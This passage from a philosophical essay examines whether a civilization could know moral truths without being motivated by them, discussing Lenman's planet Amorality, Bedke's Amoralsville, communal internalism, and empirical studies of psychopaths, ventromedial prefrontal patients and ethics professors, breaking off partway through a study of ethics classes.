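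A defender of Smith can fairly point out that the Daleks are fictional, and that Lenman can't prove a *fully* rational mind could have their aims just by describing them as rational. But no one has shown that it couldn't. Parfit could say that the Daleks have decisive reasons to stop exterminating people and are failing to respond to them. That may be true, but it doesn't protect their victims.

Lenman's second worry is that reason might bring everyone to agree on something awful. If every starting point leads to the same conclusion, some people will end up very far from where they began, and we might be among them. We cannot be sure in advance that the Daleks would lose the argument. Lenman thinks that if they won, we would lose interest in the requirements of reason and keep our values.

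Many of us would probably react like that, but a realist can say that our reaction would show only how attached we are to our present values, and people have been attached to bad values before. Someone who would reject any sufficiently unwelcome result is hoping that other civilizations will come to agree with them, rather than hoping for moral discovery.

### Facts that move only those who already care

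Peter Railton and David Brink defend a kind of moral realism on which moral facts need not give everyone a reason to act. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) roughly equates what is morally right with what would be rational from a social point of view that gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. "Rational" here concerns only which means would best serve those interests. Such facts depend on what human beings are like, what matters to them and how different ways of living affect them, and we can investigate them much as we investigate other facts about society. Railton describes such moral values as objective "without being cosmic."

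Knowing such a fact gives you a reason to act if you care about the interests involved or about being able to justify yourself to others, but not necessarily otherwise. Railton illustrates this with David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can agree that his attitude is unjust and then ask, "But what is that to me?" He understands the word, and even uses the idea of justice in his schemes, because it helps him to know who is truly just and who only seems to be.

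Railton denies that this excuses the Knave, and he compares morality with logic. Suppose you have mixed up your memories of two old acquaintances, so that your beliefs contain a contradiction that will never matter. You may have no good reason to look for it, but your beliefs are still inconsistent. Similarly, the Knave still ought to be just even if justice would not benefit him.

Railton also explains moral progress without assuming that anyone is moved by moral facts as such. When a society ignores some people's interests, those people tend to resist, and their resistance pushes its norms towards serving everyone. He expects this to work best for rules against violence, theft and broken promises, since almost anybody can harm others in these ways. It should work less well for slavery or caste, where one side has far more power. By the same reasoning, we might expect a civilization of strangers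 to develop fair rules for dealing with those who could cause it trouble, but we could expect much less for anyone too weak to resist.

### Whether wanting to do what is right is a fetish

Externalists like Railton and Brink have to explain why people's motives usually change when their moral judgements do. Smith argued that they cannot do this without giving an unattractive picture of good people. Suppose you plan to vote for one party and a friend convinces you that it would be right to vote for the other. If you are a good person, you will normally come to want to do so. Smith thought that if the new judgement did not itself produce this desire, you must have derived it from an existing desire to do whatever was right.

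But good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends and children. Smith said that someone who cares about these things only because it is right to do so makes a fetish of morality. Faraci and McPherson say that a good person who judges that she ought to help you should be moved by the fact that you need help.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied that the desire to be moral need not be so cold or so dominant. A good person can have it alongside her love for particular people. It can also lead her to care for its own sake about something she first treated only as a means to being moral. Ruth might begin giving to famine relief because she thinks she should, and later come to care about the people it helps.

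Faraci and McPherson suggest another reply, that ordinary good people have a patchwork of motives, including kindness, respect for others, love for certain people and a desire to be able to justify what they do. These motives overlap enough to explain why people usually act on their moral judgements, but vary enough to explain why some do so more reliably than others. The patchwork also has gaps where we would expect them. Many people say they are convinced they ought to be vegan but feel no motivation to change, and it is hard to feel much about the suffering of distant animals while drinking a glass of milk.

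Both replies seem to answer Smith's charge, but they have different implications for moral discovery. The patchwork works best for duties that people's affections already support. A surprising moral truth may well concern someone or something that nobody yet cares about, as in the case of the vegans. To act on such a truth, people would probably need the general desire to do what is right, and it would help if that desire worked as Svavarsdóttir describes.

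### Facts that rank outcomes and demand nothing

On Townend's purely evaluative realism, moral facts only rank outcomes as better or worse. This puts him at odds with Parfit, who thinks that to call suffering bad *is* to say that we have reason to prevent it. Townend has to deny this connection between goodness and reasons, because otherwise accepting facts about value would commit him to the reasons he has removed.

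One objection is that morality is supposed to guide action, and a ranking does not require anyone to choose the top option. Townend replies that several familiar ethical theories can do without duties. Scalar utilitarianism, for instance, ranks acts by how much well-being they produce and draws no line between right and wrong, but people can still consult it when deciding what to do. He also argues that we can derive limited practical norms from facts about value together with general claims about human psychology.

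The appeal to human psychology is reasonable, but it makes the guidance depend on what human beings are like. If Ruth wants the world to be better, it will help her to know that relieving the famine would improve it. A Dalek could know the same thing and act no differently. Like Railton's facts, purely evaluative facts guide only those who already care.

### Felt value

Neil Sinhababu and Sharon Hewitt Rawlette start from experience instead. They think that pleasure is good and that we can tell this from how it feels. Sinhababu says you can attend to your experience of pleasure and notice that it is good, just as you can attend to your experience of lemon yellow and notice that it is bright. Rawlette uses the term "normative qualia" for felt qualities that are good or bad in themselves.

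On this view, you learn that pleasure is good by feeling it, without needing a special faculty for detecting value. The experience inclines you to believe that pleasure is good, and you will usually also want it to continue. Any mind that can feel pleasure or pain would therefore have access to these facts, however odd its other desires, while a mind that felt neither could only learn about them from others.

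When we feel pleasure, we might be noticing only that we like it, not that it is good. Railton remarks that nobody can experience happiness without being drawn to it. Parfit objects to treating this as an account of why happiness matters, because being drawn to something is only a fact about our psychology. Defenders of felt value could reply that when we are in agony, we seem to be aware of something bad and not merely of an urge to get away. Many people find that plausible, but introspection may not be precise enough to settle whether it is true.

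A harder question is whether any of this extends to other people. Suppose Ruth enjoys her dinner and concludes that her enjoyment is good. If it is good because of how it feels, the same feeling would be just as good in a stranger, and she seems to have no basis for thinking that only her own pleasure counts. An egoist might say that the experience shows only that pleasure is good *for her*. But Ruth can answer that the feeling itself contains nothing about whose it is.

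So there is a decent argument that Ruth should *believe* that other people's pleasure is good. But she is drawn to her own pleasure by experiencing it, and she doesn't experience the stranger's. She only infers that the stranger's pleasure is good, and that belief might not motivate her. For it to do so, she would have to respond to the reason it gives her, or already care about strangers. Felt value would then work as Parfit or Railton describes, and would lose its special advantage.

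Thomas Nagel thinks the gap is smaller, because he holds that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. But he admits that he is handicapped in arguing for this because he finds it self-evident. Korsgaard calls this sort of remark only an expression of confidence. Even if Nagel is right, Ruth may have a reason to help without having a motive. The Daleks, who presumably enjoy exterminating people, could know from experience that their own enjoyment is good, accept that their victims' agony is bad, and still enjoy exterminating them.

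### Whether we can have certainty without strangeness

These accounts suggest a trade-off. The more surely a kind of fact would move everyone who knew it, the more it would let us predict about strangers, but the more open it is to Mackie's charge of queerness. Magnetic facts would move everybody but seem incredible, while Railton's facts are quite ordinary but leave the Knave unmoved.

Reason-giving facts do not fit this pattern. They are the irreducible reasons that Olson finds queer, so they invite Mackie's charge, yet someone can know them and do nothing. Accepting them would therefore not make us any better at predicting what strangers will do. The trade-off holds in only one direction, since a fact guaranteed to move every possible mind would be very strange, but a strange fact need not move anyone.

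Smith's version would escape this problem if it worked. He thought that the motivation came from rationality itself and would reach every rational agent, so he did not need facts with a mysterious power to motivate. But his view depends on fully rational agents wanting the same things, and we have no good evidence that they would. Smith accepted that if they would not, there are no moral requirements of the kind he had in mind, which is close to Mackie's conclusion.

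Felt value comes closest to escaping the problem, but only for a mind's own pleasures and pains. It is not mysterious that creatures are drawn to what they enjoy, and we can expect the same of strangers if they have feelings at all. But Mackie could accept this attraction and still deny that it reveals any objective value. And most of what we hope for from a good civilization concerns how its members treat one another and outsiders, which their attraction to their own pleasure does not determine.

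That leaves the possibility that moral facts will move strangers because of what the strangers are like, rather than what the facts are like. If most civilizations consist of creatures that had to cooperate to survive, many of them may have come to care about one another, and Railton's unmysterious facts would then matter to them a good deal. We would have to study how such creatures develop to find out, and their concern could easily extend only to their own group.

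## Whether a whole civilization could know moral truth and be unmoved

Suppose the members of a civilization cared for nobody but could reliably tell us which acts were right and which were wrong. We would naturally say that they knew the moral truth and ignored it. Simple internalists cannot accept this description. On their view, people who feel no motivation are not making moral judgements, and people who make no moral judgements have no moral knowledge. Philosophers first argued about this using the case of a single unmoved person, and later considered whole planets of such people.

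### One amoralist

David Brink argues for externalism because he thinks amoralists are possible. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), a blog post that defends his argument, describes an amoralist who agrees that an act would be right but doesn't care, because he only wants what is best for himself. He might disgust us, but we would understand him perfectly well. If so, it seems that someone can judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it.

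Brink accepts that nearly everyone has moral motives. Hume thought sympathy was a deep and common human trait, and if it is, most people will have at least some desire to do what morality requires of them for the sake of others. Moral motivation can then be "widespread and predictable, even if it is neither necessary, nor universal, nor overriding." This gives us reason to expect moral motivation in Ruth's neighbours, but less reason to expect it in a species that never evolved sympathy.

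R. M. Hare had already suggested another way to understand amoralists, as people who use moral words in inverted commas. On this view, an amoralist who calls famine relief "good" is only reporting that other people call it good, as an anthropologist might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence and tells the judge, in a remorseful tone, that he knows what he did was "wrong".

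Brink complained that Hare's account does not take the amoralist seriously enough. Lenman sides with Hare in *The Externalist and the Amoralist* (1999), arguing that if Hare can explain the behaviour of real psychopaths, we need not suppose that they also make genuine moral judgements. He adds that Brink assumes externalism when he insists that we can conceive of an amoralist who does. But Hare's is only one possible interpretation of the amoralist, and most of the laypeople Shaun Nichols surveyed thought that psychopaths can understand moral requirements.

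An amoralist can also disagree with her neighbours about what is right. Lenman thinks Hare can allow for this, because an amoralist may apply her society's moral code better than the people who accept it, just as an atheist may interpret Scripture better than believers do. But she can't stray too far from the code. If the atheist said that according to St Paul the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles, we would no longer understand what he was doing.

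This limit matters for moral discovery because there may be moral truths that nobody has yet believed. If an unmoved civilization claimed to have discovered one, it could not be reporting what other people call good, so Hare's interpretation would not fit its claim.

### The planet Amorality

Lenman thinks amoralists seem possible only because we imagine them living among people who do care about morality. He asks us to imagine a planet called Amorality, where nobody cares about it. Its people are much better than we are at discovering moral facts. Their universities have morality departments, where moral scientists detect and record these facts, but nobody's desires or actions ever change as a result. They find the subject interesting, as some of us find pure mathematics. Lenman calls the story preposterous, and thinks it shouldn't be preposterous if externalism is true.

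Lenman explains the absurdity with a regress. Suppose everyone on Amorality used "good" in inverted commas, to mean whatever the others considered good. What the others considered good would then be whatever *they* thought the others considered good, and so on forever. He compares this to a contest in which entrants rank photographs of women by beauty, and the correct ranking is the one that matches the entrants' votes. People can enter such contests because they already have an ordinary idea of beauty to base their guesses on. If people only ever used the word "beauty" to guess each other's votes, nobody would know how to begin.

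An externalist will answer that the moral scientists have found a real property, goodness, and are not just reporting each other's opinions. They happen not to care about it. Lenman replies with another story about the same planet. Its people do not eat, and know nothing about creatures that do. Some of their scientists study a property called Gness just out of curiosity. When their findings reach Earth, our chefs are delighted, because the things that have Gness are exactly the things we find delicious. Lenman says that these scientists have still not been studying deliciousness, a concept they lack, and can't know, as we do, that the foods are delicious.

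This is persuasive about deliciousness, which seems to depend on how food tastes to those who eat it. But robust realists deny that goodness depends on anyone's responses in this way. They could say that goodness is more like the carbon in a diamond, which a chemist can know about even if she doesn't care about diamonds.

Lenman also asks what the moral scientists' beliefs are about, if not something that matters to them. Railton could answer that they are about what would best serve everyone's interests, counted equally, which someone could investigate without caring about those interests. Lenman thinks this kind of answer faces a dilemma. If "good" *means* some such property, it is unclear why people should be so interested in goodness. If it means something else, the externalist still has to say what. Railton could reply that we are interested in goodness because we care about the people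 affected, and that Amorality's scientists lack this interest because they don't care about those people.

Lenman considers whether an externalist could explain the absurdity of Amorality with an idea from Brink's earlier work. Brink suggested that the link between moral belief and motivation may come from human nature and the content of the moral facts. If they are facts about our own flourishing, for example, we could hardly learn them and remain indifferent. Lenman objects that a single human amoralist would then be as absurd as a planet of them, so Brink could no longer use the single amoralist as his starting example. This is a good objection to Brink's argument, but it does not show that creatures very unlike us would care about the moral facts if they learned them.

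Amorality need not be an unpleasant place to live. Lenman notes that its inhabitants might behave exactly like good citizens, as long as they do so from non-moral motives.

### Alpha and Amoralsville

Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele replied to Lenman in 2005 by imagining another planet, Alpha. Its people have a strong genetic tendency to come to want to do whatever they morally ought to do. Then a worldwide catastrophe leaves them all deeply listless. They still judge that they ought to do various things, but these judgements no longer motivate them. Gert and Mele think this could happen, and it is easier to believe in than Amorality. A depressed person can still think that she ought to visit her sick grandmother, and it would be odd if this stopped being a moral judgement because everyone else had become depressed too.

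But the people of Alpha used to be moved, and we may be willing to credit them with moral judgements only because of that. If the listlessness never lifted, then after many generations nobody would remember acting on a moral judgement, and children would learn moral words from parents who had never done so. We might then doubt that they meant by those words what their ancestors had meant. Alpha suggests that a civilization could keep its moral knowledge after losing its moral motives, but not that it could acquire the knowledge without ever having had the motives.

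Matthew Bedke's Amoralsville, from 2009, has no such history. A dictator rules this distant community and severely punishes behaviour that mostly happens to be what we would call wrong. The residents keep their contracts, respect each other's property and help those in need, but only out of fear. They have no moral words until they pick up our radio signals and learn ours. Talking about morality then becomes a fad. The residents correctly classify acts as right or wrong and acknowledge their obligations, but they never give moral considerations any weight.

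Bedke concludes that the residents are not making moral judgements, because their talk lacks an essential part of moral talk, its power to guide action. His example avoids Lenman's regress, since the residents' words get their meaning from us. But this also makes it easy to hear them as just repeating what we say, especially when their moral talk is a fad. Bedke doubts that we can learn much more from intuitions about such cases, and turns to the purpose for which moral judgement evolved. We might react differently to a community that had worked out its own moral views over centuries of careful argument and had never been moved by any of them.

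A visitor who cared only about how people behaved would probably prefer Amoralsville to Alpha. People in Amoralsville help one another, but not because they learned about morality. People on Alpha still have all their moral knowledge, but they presumably help one another much less than they used to.

### Unmoved people in a community that cares

Many people find Brink's amoralist believable but find it hard to believe that the residents of Amoralsville make moral judgements. Communal internalism fits both reactions. On this view, an individual can make a moral judgement without being moved, but only against a background in which such judgements normally motivate. Simon Blackburn grants that externalists can describe individuals who know what is right and deliberately do something else. But he thinks these people are out of joint, and that something can be out of joint only if there is a normal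 state in which it is not.

Defenders of the view differ about what the background has to be. Björklund and colleagues give the example of someone who says that a life of service is good, and who used to live by this but no longer cares about anyone else. We can easily suppose that she has kept her opinion and lost her motivation. It is harder to suppose that someone holds this opinion if she says the same thing but has never cared about other people. Jamie Dreier would accept either a past in which the person was motivated or a connection with a practice in which moral judgements often motivate people. Jon Tresan requires motivation in the person's community.

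Tresan explains his view with an analogy. A planet necessarily orbits a star because we don't call something a planet unless it does, not because its inner nature forces it into orbit. Similarly, Tresan thinks moral judgements may be ordinary beliefs that can't move anyone by themselves, and that count as *moral* only when beliefs of that kind come with motivation in the community.

According to communal internalism, a civilization could not have moral knowledge if it were wholly unmoved by it, but it could if only its rulers were unmoved. Forethought's global dictator could know exactly what was right and feel nothing, if enough of his subjects cared. Because he would decide what happened, their concern might make his beliefs count as moral judgements without improving the future.

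It is also unclear where a community ends. If Amoralsville's residents began talking to us over the radio, instead of just listening, they might join our community and so begin to make moral judgements, without learning anything new or starting to care about anyone. Communal internalists can accept this, but then whether a civilization has moral knowledge may depend partly on who its neighbours are.

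### Whether we might all be amoralists

In *Internalists Beware*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder argue that our reaction to planets like Amorality comes from comparing them with ourselves. They ask us to suppose instead that nobody on Earth has ever had a genuinely moral motive.

According to the cynical hypothesis, humans evolved to think about right and wrong because it helped them cooperate. They also evolved to dislike and punish wrongdoing in *others*. This gave everyone a reason to appear moral, and because we are most convincing when we believe our own story, we came to think that we act for moral reasons. On this view, we actually act morally when looking bad would harm us too much, and otherwise find a way to do as we like while still thinking well of ourselves.

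As an illustration, Björnsson and Francén Olinder describe an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues asked people to assign a rewarding task and a boring one to themselves and a stranger. The participants were alone and could toss a coin. Of those who didn't, 90% gave themselves the rewarding task, but so did 90% of those who said they had tossed it. When Batson's team put people in front of a mirror in a later experiment, the figure for those who tossed the coin fell to 50%, as expected from a fair coin.

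Björnsson and Francén Olinder think the cynical hypothesis is probably false. If we discovered that it was true, they think we would conclude that our moral judgements work differently from how we had thought, not that nobody had ever made one. We would still want to keep track of what people think is wrong, since their opinions would still affect how they treat one another. They contrast this with witches, who interested people because of their supposed magical powers. When people learned that nobody has such powers, they concluded that there were no witches.

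The argument resembles one that Saul Kripke made about tigers. If we found reptiles that looked like tigers in a remote jungle, we would say that they weren't tigers, because they differ from the animals we know. But if it turned out that all the tigers we had ever seen were reptiles, we would say that tigers are reptiles. So the concept of a tiger does not require tigers to be mammals. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think Amorality is like the case of the remote jungle, and that internalists have mistaken its difference from us for an impossibility.

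Even so, the people in their story differ considerably from the inhabitants of Amorality. They don't care whether their own acts are wrong, but they dislike other people's wrongdoing and punish it. Lenman set aside anyone whose moral judgements had some effect of this kind. If his amoralist thought swearing was wrong, she would still swear, and she would feel no inclination to discourage others or to raise her children not to. A communal internalist could therefore retreat to the claim that moral judgements must motivate people to do something, even if only to blame their neighbours. Björnsson and Francén Olinder have not shown that a community could make moral judgements that had no effect on anyone.

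They also leave open a kind of internalism that depends on empirical discovery. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and many philosophers now think nothing else could be water. Psychologists might similarly discover that human moral judgements motivate by their nature, and we might then decide that the unmotivating states of some alien species were too different to count as moral judgements.

### Whether our brains explain the intuition

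In 2023, Brendan Cline sketched a different explanation, a form of externalism on which human moral judgements and motives reliably go together because of the brain mechanisms we happen to use to evaluate things. On this account, people who judge without being moved do depend on a background of judgements that motivate, and no community of *beings like us* could have judgements and motives that were radically disconnected. But this would be a fact about our brains, not about the concept of a moral judgement.

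Cline claims only that his sketch might be correct. He argues that if so, communal internalists can't support their view just by pointing out that unmoved judgements depend on motivating ones. They would have to show that this dependence holds for every possible mind, which Cline thinks they could not do without first showing that externalism is false.

If he is right, our intuitions about distant planets are poor evidence about creatures with different brains. We may find Amorality preposterous because we can't help imagining its scientists as people, and people who thought so hard about right and wrong would probably come to care about it. That would give us reason to expect human civilizations to care about moral truth, but we could not assume that other civilizations would.

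### A community that cares about something else

The inhabitants of Amorality and Amoralsville do not guide their actions by any moral or quasi-moral ideas. Matti Eklund describes a community that does. Its words "good", "right" and "ought" play the same part in its members' lives as ours do in ours. Members use these words to deliberate, and they generally try to do what they say they "ought" to do. But their words apply to different acts. Their word "right" might, for example, apply to whatever brings glory to the nation. They could then be entirely correct about what is "right" in their sense, and do it conscientiously, without doing what is right in ours.

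Now suppose they also learn our language. They come to know that conquering their neighbours is wrong, in our sense, and they go on doing it because it is "right" in theirs. If we tell them they ought to stop, they can agree that this is true, and reply that in their sense of "ought" we ought to join in. A realist will want to say that our concepts are the correct ones to live by. But the conquerors may have their own sense of "correct" too, and could say that their concepts are the "correct" ones in that sense.

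Whether such a community is possible depends on what fixes the meaning of moral words. Some naturalists think these words refer to whatever has causally regulated their use, much as "water" refers to H2O. Two communities could then easily use "right" in the same way but about different things. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu argues against this theory. He imagines that you wake up injured after a spaceship crash and judge that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. A nurse then tells you that total happiness has regulated moral concepts on your home planet, and that pushing the man would increase it. She adds that the crash has probably scrambled your moral judgement. Sinhababu thinks this would not settle whether it is right to push him.

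If Sinhababu is correct, we can't infer that the conquerors are making true claims about something else just because glory has always regulated their use of the word. They may be talking about the same thing we are and be wrong about it. Eklund also considers the idea that a word's role in deliberation determines what it refers to. On that view, any word that people used as we use "right" would apply to the acts that are really right.

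If the conquerors have false beliefs about what is right, a good argument might correct those beliefs, and they would then change their behaviour, because they try to do what they think is right. But if they have a rival concept of rightness, teaching them what is right in our sense would give them information they had no use for, and learning more about what is "right" in their sense would only make them better at pursuing glory.

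### What depends on calling it knowledge

Even if the internalists are right and nobody on Amorality has moral knowledge, its people will act as they always have and treat no one better. The records in its morality departments will also stay the same. In the same way, by Tresan's definition, the Earth would stop being a planet if a passing star pulled it away from the Sun, but it would still be made of the same rock. Leonard Dung makes a similar point about artificial minds.

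In the chain from moral facts to a good future, internalism strengthens the link from knowledge to motivation but weakens the link from facts to knowledge. An advanced civilization would be good at finding things out, so we might expect it to collect the kind of information that Amorality has. But if moral knowledge also requires a motive, that skill may not be enough to acquire it.

Some internalists would deny that the unmoved civilization has all the information. John McDowell and others have argued that anyone who sees clearly what is right will be motivated to do it. On this view, Amorality's inhabitants are unmoved because they have failed to grasp something that their records leave out. But if they could learn the missing part without coming to care about anything new, they might remain unmoved. If they couldn't, what they lack is at least partly the concern itself, and we would still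 need some reason to expect them to develop it.

On a stronger form of internalism, certain beliefs produce a desire in any mind that holds them, whatever it wanted before. If this were true, teaching moral truths to strangers would change what they did. But this is a claim about how minds work, so we could not establish it by deciding who counts as making a moral judgement.

The question of what to call the unmoved civilization may not have a single answer. *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality* discusses students who read Peter Singer's argument for giving to famine relief and are not moved by it. It concludes that we may be using "moral judgement" for several kinds of judgement, not all connected to motivation in the same way. If so, it would be clearer to separate what a civilization can tell us about right and wrong from what its members are inclined to do.

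Whether Amorality's findings count as knowledge could still matter if moral knowledge is valuable in itself, or if people are more to blame for doing wrong knowingly. But if the findings reached someone who cared about doing what is right, she could act on them without first deciding whether Amorality's scientists had known what they were talking about. Similarly, Lenman's chefs benefit from research by scientists who have never tasted anything, and Ronald Milo suggested that people might consult an amoralist who was an expert on moral questions.

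## Evidence that moral judgement and motivation come apart

Lenman's planet is imaginary, but some real people seem to know right from wrong without caring much about it. Psychologists have looked for them among psychopaths, people with a personality disorder marked by callousness, dishonesty and a lack of guilt. Neurologists have described patients who became indifferent after a brain injury. We can also ask whether ethics professors behave better than their colleagues, and whether AI models act on the moral views they express.

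To provide a clear example of moral knowledge without motivation, a study must establish both that a person has the knowledge and that they lack the motive. Most of the studies establish one of these at best.

### Psychopathic offenders

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would bring a benefit, usually saving other people. Seven involved harm at a distance, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, and the other 14 involved harm up close, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

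All three groups accepted the distant harms more readily than the close ones, and the psychopaths did not differ significantly from the rest. The groups also gave similar answers about the importance of keeping promises and not stealing. Yet in a separate stress test, the psychopaths' cortisol levels did not rise as the other men's did, which suggests that their emotional responses were flatter. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong as well as anyone but do not care.

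The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could have detected only a large difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would help others, the psychopaths were 20 to 40% more willing to do it. The researchers also asked the men "Would you X?", which is about what they would do, not what is right. They did not measure whether the men cared about morality. They inferred that the psychopaths didn't care, based on their crimes and flat emotions, but the other offenders had committed murders and sexual offences at similar rates.

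Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave ten dilemmas to 102 French university students, most of them women. They asked the students both whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save many and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is some evidence that people can share a judgement and choose differently, but the effect barely reached statistical significance and the choices were hypothetical.

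Tassy and colleagues suggest that earlier results conflicted because some researchers had asked about judgement and others about choice. They classify Cima's study as one about judgement. But Cima reports asking about choice and still finding no difference, so their suggestion does not explain that result.

These dilemmas are poor tests of moral knowledge because philosophers disagree about the answers. In one of Tassy's dilemmas, a person can divert deadly fumes away from 53 hospital patients and into a room where one patient is sleeping. Someone who would do it may be callous, or may care a great deal about the 53.

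### Telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention

Another test uses less controversial cases. Hitting a waiter is a moral wrong, while wearing pyjamas to a restaurant only breaks a convention. In the 1990s, James Blair found that adult psychopaths tended to treat the two kinds of act as equally forbidden, which suggested that they did not grasp what distinguishes moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

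Prisoners might call every act morally wrong to make a good impression. To prevent this, Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, asked 109 offenders to sort a list of acts into moral and conventional wrongs and told them that exactly half belonged in each category. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others.

In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) objects that this hint made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, so the more intelligent offenders may just have noticed how other people use moral words. Those who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist also did worse, as we would expect if they relied on their own judgement when intelligence wasn't enough. If Levy is right, some of the offenders were making something like Hare's inverted-commas judgements.

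### What the studies show together

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual answers on dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true figure may be lower. Larsen cites this and other reviews as showing little evidence for the popular belief that psychopaths cannot make moral judgements.

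Although the average correlation was small, the individual studies did not consistently find no difference, with correlations ranging from −0.41 to 0.67. Most of the participants were students or members of the public, not psychopathic offenders. Marshall and colleagues also analysed a separate set of studies, with 4,294 participants, on what people consider relevant when they decide whether something is wrong. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26.

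Later researchers have looked for more specific differences. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) report three studies in which psychopathic traits affected judgements about frightening people but barely affected judgements about hurting them physically. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy are associated with opposite moral decisions, so a single total score may hide both effects.

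*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that bears more directly on whether psychopaths know the rules. The researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If more psychopathic people differed only in what they thought society condemned, psychopathy should have been related to the answers in the same way in both groups. The results suggested that more psychopathic people differ somewhat in what they think society condemns, and also in their own standards.

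Many psychopaths know most of ordinary morality, but some of their indifference may come with different moral opinions, so it is too simple to say that they know what is wrong and don't care. Nor has anyone shown that they have no moral motivation at all, which a counterexample to simple internalism would require. We can be more confident that moral knowledge does not predict behaviour well, because people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on most of these tests but commit many more crimes.

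### Patients who stopped acting on what they knew

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, can change an adult's character while leaving intelligence intact. Patients can still describe the right thing to do in a given situation, but they often become irresponsible and feel little guilt about the harm they cause. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argued that these patients make moral judgements that do not motivate them. She concluded that internalism is either false or too weak to be interesting.

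Michael Cholbi replied that the patients might reason well about morality without believing any of it. You can work out that if enslaving people is wrong then selling them is wrong, without having a view about whether either is wrong. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that the patients could not use this kind of reasoning alone to work out whether selling people *is* wrong. But they give the same answers as everyone else when researchers ask them questions like that.

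To explain this, Roskies proposed that we need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. Similarly, people with damage to the hippocampus struggle to form new memories but can still recall events from before their injury. If she is right, adults with damage to the ventromedial cortex would keep the moral knowledge they already had, while people who had the damage from early in life would have trouble learning about morality at all. There is some evidence that they do have this trouble.

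If Roskies is right, the adult patients resemble the people of Alpha, who stopped caring only after they had learned about morality. The people of Amorality would be more like the children, and might never have acquired moral concepts. But this would hold only for minds that learn about morality as humans do.

There are two reasons to doubt that the patients are such a clear example. The first is that their judgements are not entirely normal. They are more willing than other people to endorse pushing the man off the footbridge, and Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, found that they judge failed attempts to harm someone less harshly. Researchers also disagree about whether the patients can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Roskies thinks they can, while Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism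 and Normativity*, lists insensitivity to the distinction among their symptoms.

Nothing so far proves that these patients lack moral motivation, either. As Bruni (2012) points out, people can have a moral motive and still break moral rules because another motive is stronger. Ruth's refusal at the door was ambiguous in the same way.

Jasser adds that the patients also fail to look after themselves. One of them, EVR, kept his ability to reason but needed two hours to get ready for work, and sometimes spent the whole day shaving and washing his hair. In a gambling game, patients kept choosing cards that paid well at first but lost them money overall. Psychopaths are often imprudent too. Jasser concludes that both groups have trouble acting on norms in general, and that internalists should apply their claim to judgements about what one ought to do all things considered.

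This makes the patients less helpful for predicting what civilizations will do. A civilization whose members could not act on any of their plans would probably never become advanced. A civilization that pursues its own aims very competently and ignores morality is more worrying, but neither EVR nor the typical imprisoned psychopath is much like that.

### People who study ethics for a living

Ethics professors are competent, have no known deficit in caring, and have spent years thinking about what is right. If moral knowledge reliably improved behaviour, we might expect them to behave better than other academics.

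In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects in the United States about eight issues, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, donating blood and organs, and giving to charity. For some issues, they also checked what people actually did. Ethicists expressed stricter views on some questions but did not clearly behave better on any of them.

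Opinion and behaviour differed most on eating meat. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers, a difference that could be due to chance. Ethicists also held stricter views about giving to charity, but their views and behaviour were less closely related on this issue than on any other.

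Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. Vegetarianism was the exception, since the German-speaking ethicists held stricter views about it and also reported eating less meat.

These surveys test how much better people with moral expertise behave, so they cannot show whether a failure to behave better comes from a lack of motivation or of knowledge. Ethicists may be too weakly motivated to change their habits, or they may know no more than their colleagues about matters like answering students' emails. The comparison also provides little evidence about cause and effect. If people who find it hard to be good are drawn to ethics, studying it may have improved them without making them better than everybody else. Even so, the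 results are discouraging for anyone who expects a civilization to become good by doing more moral philosophy.

### A class that changed what students bought

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided the problem of who chooses to study ethics by assigning 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a related video and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then looked at 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

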